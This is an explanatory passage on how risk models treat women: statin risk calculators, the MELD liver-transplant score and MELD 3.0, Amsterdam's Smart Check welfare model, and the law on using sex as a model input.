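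Agata Foryciarz and her colleagues at Stanford tested two of these approaches on the same patients. They studied predictions of the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which American doctors use to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The guidelines recommend considering a statin at a risk above 7.5% and a high-intensity one above 20%. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) explains that overestimating a patient's risk may lead her to take a drug she doesn't need, while underestimating it may leave her without one that would have prevented a heart attack.

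The researchers used data on more than 25,000 people aged 40 to 79 and built three versions of a risk calculator. The first was an ordinary model with sex and race among its inputs. They made the second by recalibrating the first separately for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They trained the third with a penalty for differences between the four groups in false positive and false negative rates. *Equalised odds* is the standard that both rates should be the same across groups.

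The third version brought the error rates closer together by making the risk scores inaccurate. People to whom it gave a 20% risk had an actual risk of about 44%, with a wide margin of error, and people to whom it gave 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4%. A doctor who followed the guidelines would have given statins to some patients too readily and withheld stronger treatment from others who needed it. The AUC was 0.82, against 0.83 for the ordinary model, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the inaccurate scores.

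Recalibration worked well at the lower threshold, where it cut the average error from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1. It worked less well at the 20% threshold, where the ordinary model had overestimated Black men's risk by about 3 points and the recalibrated one underestimated it by about 7, although both figures are uncertain. The researchers had only about 2,500 people for the recalibration, few of them at high risk, and splitting a sample that small into four groups can replace a systematic error with a random one.

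Recalibration also made the error rates of the four groups more unequal. Foryciarz and her colleagues accept this because doctors act on the risk itself, and a 7.5% risk should lead to the same advice for a woman as for a man. Their results cover sex and race together, so they don't show how much women in particular gained.

### How the US liver score ranked women too low

Since 2002, the United States has ranked patients who are waiting for a liver by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). The score estimates the risk of dying within three months and runs from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores generally get earlier offers. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the original formula:

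MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

Women tend to have lower creatinine readings than men with the same kidney function because they have less muscle. *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide from the national transplant network (OPTN), explains that the old liver allocation score, which used creatinine, therefore often underestimated women's risk of dying on the waiting list. Creatinine is also the main suspected cause of the GRACE score's errors about women.

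Suppose a man has a creatinine level of 2.0 milligrams per decilitre, and a woman whose kidneys work equally badly has a level of 1.7, 15% lower. Her score is lower by 9.57 × ln(2.0/1.7), or about 1.6 points. Because the formula uses logarithms, the difference depends only on the ratio of the two readings, so she would lose the same 1.6 points if they were 3.0 and 2.55. She would lose nothing if both readings were below 1, because the formula would treat them both as 1.

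A version the network adopted in 2016 added blood sodium. With normal sodium the woman still lost 1.6 points, but with very low sodium (125 millimoles per litre) she lost only 0.9. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the use of creatinine lowered women's scores by up to 2.4 points.

Under the old rules, women were 8.6% more likely than men to die on the waiting list and 14.4% less likely to receive a liver from a dead donor, according to Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022). Heimbach, one of the developers of the new score, attributed this mainly to creatinine, but also to women's shorter average height and to the excessive extra points given to patients with liver cancer, most of whom are men.

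#### What MELD 3.0 changed

On 13 July 2023 the network switched to MELD 3.0, which adds 1.33 points for women. It also includes albumin and caps creatinine at 3.

When albumin is 3.5 grams per decilitre, the new formula gives creatinine a weight of 11.14, so a woman whose creatinine is 15% lower than a man's loses 1.8 points. The 1.33 points added for women make up most of that loss. When albumin is 2.5, the loss is 1.5 points and the added points nearly cancel it. If the man's creatinine is 4.0 and the woman's is 3.4, the formula counts both as 3, so she loses nothing and still gets the 1.33 points. A woman with creatinine below 1 also gets them, although the old formula had not penalised her for a low reading.

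The bonus is therefore about right for many women but too large or too small for others. It also does nothing for men with wasted muscles, whose creatinine is misleading for the same reason. A measure of kidney function that doesn't depend on muscle would help both groups.

Researchers have proposed ways to change the creatinine input to the MELD score. *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization*, a German study, considers adjusting each woman's creatinine reading before it enters the formula, and calls this more laborious than MELD 3.0. Another option is to replace creatinine with an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. But the usual formulas for that estimate use the patient's sex, so the new score would still depend on sex, though less visibly.

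For adults, the 1.33 points depend on a field OPTN created called "Sex for Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", which can differ from a patient's sex at birth. OPTN suggests, for example, that hospitals consider entering "female" for a transgender woman who takes feminising hormones. That makes sense for a correction concerned with muscle, although the field has only two options. All patients aged 12 to 17 get the points, including boys, because OPTN found no gap between the sexes at that age.

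### Whether the new liver score worked

Women got more transplants after the policy changed. HRSA's *Six-Month Monitoring Report for Updated Liver Urgency Policy Shows Continued Success* counts 1,751 transplants for women from deceased donors in the first six months, up from 1,498 in the six months before. Kwong, Schladt and colleagues report in *Liver Transplant Rates Have Equalized between Males and Females with MELD 3.0* that women's rate rose from about 92 to 106 transplants per 100 years of waiting, while men's stayed just above 100.

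It is harder to tell how many women's lives this saved. AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024), a press release from the American liver association, compares the year before the change with the year after. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025), a hospital group's summary of a multicentre study, makes the same comparison. Di Napoli and colleagues followed patients for 180 days instead of 90.

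| Outcome, before → after | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died or became too sick within 90 days (AASLD) | 14.4% → 9.1% | 9.9% → 7.7% | 4.5 → 1.4 |
| Survived 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% → 92.1% | 93.6% → 93.2% | 2.1 → 1.1 |
| Survived 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% → 92.3% | 93.9% → 92.8% | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Had a transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% → 50.6% | 51.7% → 53.8% | 5.7 → 3.2 |

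The first row contains the most impressive figures, but the new score does not explain all of the 5.3-point fall in dropout among women. Men's dropout also fell, by 2.2 points, because better technology had made more livers usable. If women's dropout would have fallen by the same 2.2 points without the new score, the score accounts for about 3 points of the fall. If it would instead have fallen by the same proportion as men's, to 11.2%, the score accounts for about 2 points.

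A fall in women's dropout may overstate the benefit of the new formula, because hospitals may have started to list women who were slightly less ill. Women's share of new registrations rose from 40.1% to 43.4%, and UPMC reports that the median score of newly listed women, calculated with the new formula in both years, fell from 22 to 21. Such a change in listing would have lowered women's dropout a little without making any woman better off.

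In Di Napoli and colleagues' figures, the gap between women's and men's survival halved after MELD 3.0 was introduced, although they conclude that it failed to improve women's survival relative to men's. The gap shrank by about 0.4 points, but their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 1.5 points on that change, so the gap could have closed completely or grown. Their headline figure, a 16% higher risk of death for women, combines the periods before and after MELD 3.0, so it can't show whether the new score helped. Taken together, all these results suggest that women's access to transplants improved and that their survival on the list probably improved a little.

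#### What body size still explains

Women who received a transplant in the year after the change had a median score of 29, compared with 26 for men, so they were still sicker by the time they got a liver. AASLD quotes Allison Kwong, who led the study and helped develop MELD 3.0, as saying that the new score doesn't address differences in body size. A small patient often can't take a large donor's liver, so her surgeon has to turn down offers that a bigger patient could accept.

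Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, examined the records of 60,159 patients. Before the change, women's odds of a transplant were 0.86 times men's. When they adjusted for height, the ratio was 1.01, so the difference disappeared.

This doesn't prove that poorly fitting livers explain the whole gap. Short people tend to have less muscle, so adjusting for height may also remove part of the effect of creatinine. Shorter women did gain the most from MELD 3.0, and HRSA found that transplant rates had become more equal across height groups.

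The gains seem to have faded. Tanaka and colleagues estimate that the new score multiplied women's odds relative to men's by 1.36 at first and by 1.18 after three months. By September 2024 the estimate was 0.81, which would leave women worse off than before the change. UPMC, however, reports that its gap seemed to shrink further in the second half of the first year.

The studies may disagree partly because they included different patients. On the day of the switch, thousands of women already on the list gained points, and those near the top may have received livers quickly. That would produce a burst of transplants followed by a decline. UPMC's study followed only newly registered patients, so it would have missed most of this burst. A backlog alone can't easily explain a fall below the starting point, but the 0.81 is the end of a fitted trend and could be far from the true value. More recent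 data should resolve the disagreement.

Giving extra points to short patients would be a more direct remedy. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research in which one or two points for the shortest 8% reduced the gap in deaths. The developers of MELD 3.0 considered height but chose sex because its effect was larger and more consistent. The 1.33 points correct an underestimate of women's risk, whereas points for height would compensate short patients for having fewer suitable livers, which would be a reason to give them even if the score already measured their risk accurately.

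### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a model by reweighting its training data. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and picked out those that needed investigation. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that when the city tested the first version of its model in 2022, the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

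The city decided to correct only the bias by nationality, which it did by giving some applicants in the training data more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The developers count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among the applicants who did not need investigation, they count each Western one as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. In the weighted data, 50 out of 100 applicants in each group needed investigation, so the model is less likely to treat inputs correlated with nationality as warning signs.

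Reweighting is a good correction if prejudiced caseworkers created the original difference, but if the difference was real, reweighting makes the model learn something false. Amsterdam could not easily tell which was the case because, by its own admission, its labels depended on subjective judgements.

In tests on earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost vanished. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at finding applications worth investigating. Neither advantage appeared in the 2023 pilot, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be. The model also flagged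 more people than the caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

#### What caused the bias against women

Removing one bias can create another. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

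Reweighting alone, though, is a poor explanation for the bias against women. According to Lighthouse Reports, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men as often as before when the city ran it on the earlier applications. The bias turned against women only when the city used the model on new applicants. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the staff who decided whether a flag was justified may have judged them differently now that their decisions had consequences. Those decisions were the only ground truth available, and the city's caseworkers had a record of wrongly suspecting women.

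Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher than the men's, but the gap of 4 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

The city's choice of measure could also have produced a gap. The city divided the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, not just by those whose applications were in order. Suppose the model flagged 20% of both the women and the men whose applications were in order. If 90% of women's applications and 74% of men's were in order, it would wrongly flag 18% of all women and 14.8% of all men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, even though the false positive rate was 20% for both groups.

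The model flagged so many people because it greatly overestimated how many needed investigation. More than half of the people in its training data had needed it, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have corrected the number of flags but is less sure that it would have removed the bias.

To find the cause, the city could have scored the pilot applications with both the original and the reweighted model. If both had wrongly flagged more women, reweighting would not have been the cause. The city could also have tested the labels by asking staff to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the score or the applicant's sex. The project's manager wanted another 12 months for testing, but the alderman in charge said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias.

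He had good reason to stop, since the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But the city went back to using caseworkers even though its own test had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision. The pilot can't show whether the model would have treated women who apply for welfare worse than the caseworkers do, because the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot.

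### What the law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders from discriminating by sex, and the regulation that puts it into practice bars them from using sex in credit scores even when that would make the scores more accurate. Outside mortgage lending, a lender generally may not even ask applicants their sex. These rules exclude four of the corrections in the table above: sex as an input, separate models, recalibration by sex and separate thresholds. A lender that finds it is overcharging women, the problem found in the lending audit, can still look for better inputs. It is less clear whether the lender may reweight its training data by sex.

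European law on insurance reached a similar position in 2011. A directive from 2004 required insurers to charge women and men the same, but let member states exempt them where reliable statistics showed that sex affected the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged Belgium's use of the exemption. The European Court of Justice ruled that an exemption without a time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. The exemption ended in December 2012, after which even sound statistics could not justify charging women and men different prices.

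The ruling helped women in some markets and hurt them in others. Young women had usually paid less than young men for car insurance because they had fewer serious accidents, and they lost that advantage. Women buying a pension for life had received less per year than men because women live longer, and insurers now had to offer them the same rate. Insurers may still use a factor that is linked to sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if it affects the risk independently of sex.

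A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his COMPAS risk scores, which took gender into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that this use of gender violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using gender served no discriminatory purpose if it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. It allowed courts to consider the scores but not to base a sentence on them alone, and required written warnings about their limits.

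Loomis was a man, and a score that accounts for women's lower risk will look harsher to men by comparison. He did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional ground on which US courts usually examine unequal treatment of the sexes, so the ruling leaves open whether a score that uses gender would survive that challenge. The ruling is also binding only in Wisconsin.

#### Rules about results

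The bans on using sex restrict what goes into a model, but other rules cover its results. Under the American doctrine of *disparate impact*, employers may not use hiring criteria that exclude women and are unrelated to the job, even if those criteria ignore sex. A job-related test can also be unlawful if applicants show that a less discriminatory one would have served the employer equally well. An employer with an inaccurate sex-blind model therefore has a reason to look for better inputs.

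An executive order in April 2025 made enforcing this doctrine a low priority for federal agencies, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the lending rules. The order could not repeal the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as those in the Workday case have done.

EU law has a similar ban on indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that put one sex at a particular disadvantage unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of high-risk systems must also examine their training data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include those that score borrowers, select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The Act originally applied these duties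 from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

The Act doesn't specify an error measure or an acceptable gap. Amsterdam had examined its data, chosen a measure and corrected a bias before its pilot began, so a city could meet much of this duty and still end up with a model like Smart Check.

### For and against sex-blind models

Many people object to judging a person by the average of a group she did not choose to join. A careful young man pays more for car insurance because other young men have accidents. Using any input has this effect to some extent. A careful owner of an old car pays more for a loan because other owners of old cars default, but he can buy a newer car. Employers and lenders also have a long history of refusing people jobs and credit because of their sex.

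A more practical argument for sex-blind models is that permission to use sex as an input would allow uses that hurt women as well as uses that help them. A lender could lower women's scores wherever women default more often. The Austrian employment service relied on this permission when its model deducted points for being a woman. Legislators could allow only the uses that help women, but men like Loomis would then have a stronger complaint.

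The difference between women and men may also change over time or from place to place. In Broward County, women's reoffending scores were one or two points too high. Subtracting two points from every woman's score would have been a mistake in Pennington County, South Dakota, where police rearrested women and men at nearly the same rate. Anyone who uses sex as an input therefore has to keep checking that the correction is still right.

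The main argument for including sex as an input is that leaving it out is not neutral when doing so makes predictions wrong for women. The sex-blind car loan model refused more unmarried women than the model that included sex, and anyone defending the sex-blind model has to explain to those women why equal treatment requires this. A sex-blind model may still treat women differently through inputs such as part-time work, without anyone having decided how it should.

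The case for using sex as an input is strongest in medicine, especially when it helps to interpret a measurement. A creatinine level of 1.7 indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, so a score that ignores sex treats two different states of health as the same. The case is weaker for predicting reoffending or loan repayment, where sex stands in for unmeasured differences in behaviour and circumstances, some of which may result from discrimination.

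Even in medicine, sex often stands in for a better measure. MELD 3.0, for example, adds 1.33 points for women in place of a measure of kidney function that doesn't depend on muscle. This suggests using sex where it prevents a serious error and replacing it once a better input is available.

A bank can keep applicants' sex out of its model and still record it for an auditor, who needs it to check whether the predictions are right for women. American mortgage lenders must ask applicants their sex and report it to the government so that regulators can look for discrimination, but they may not use it to decide who gets a loan.
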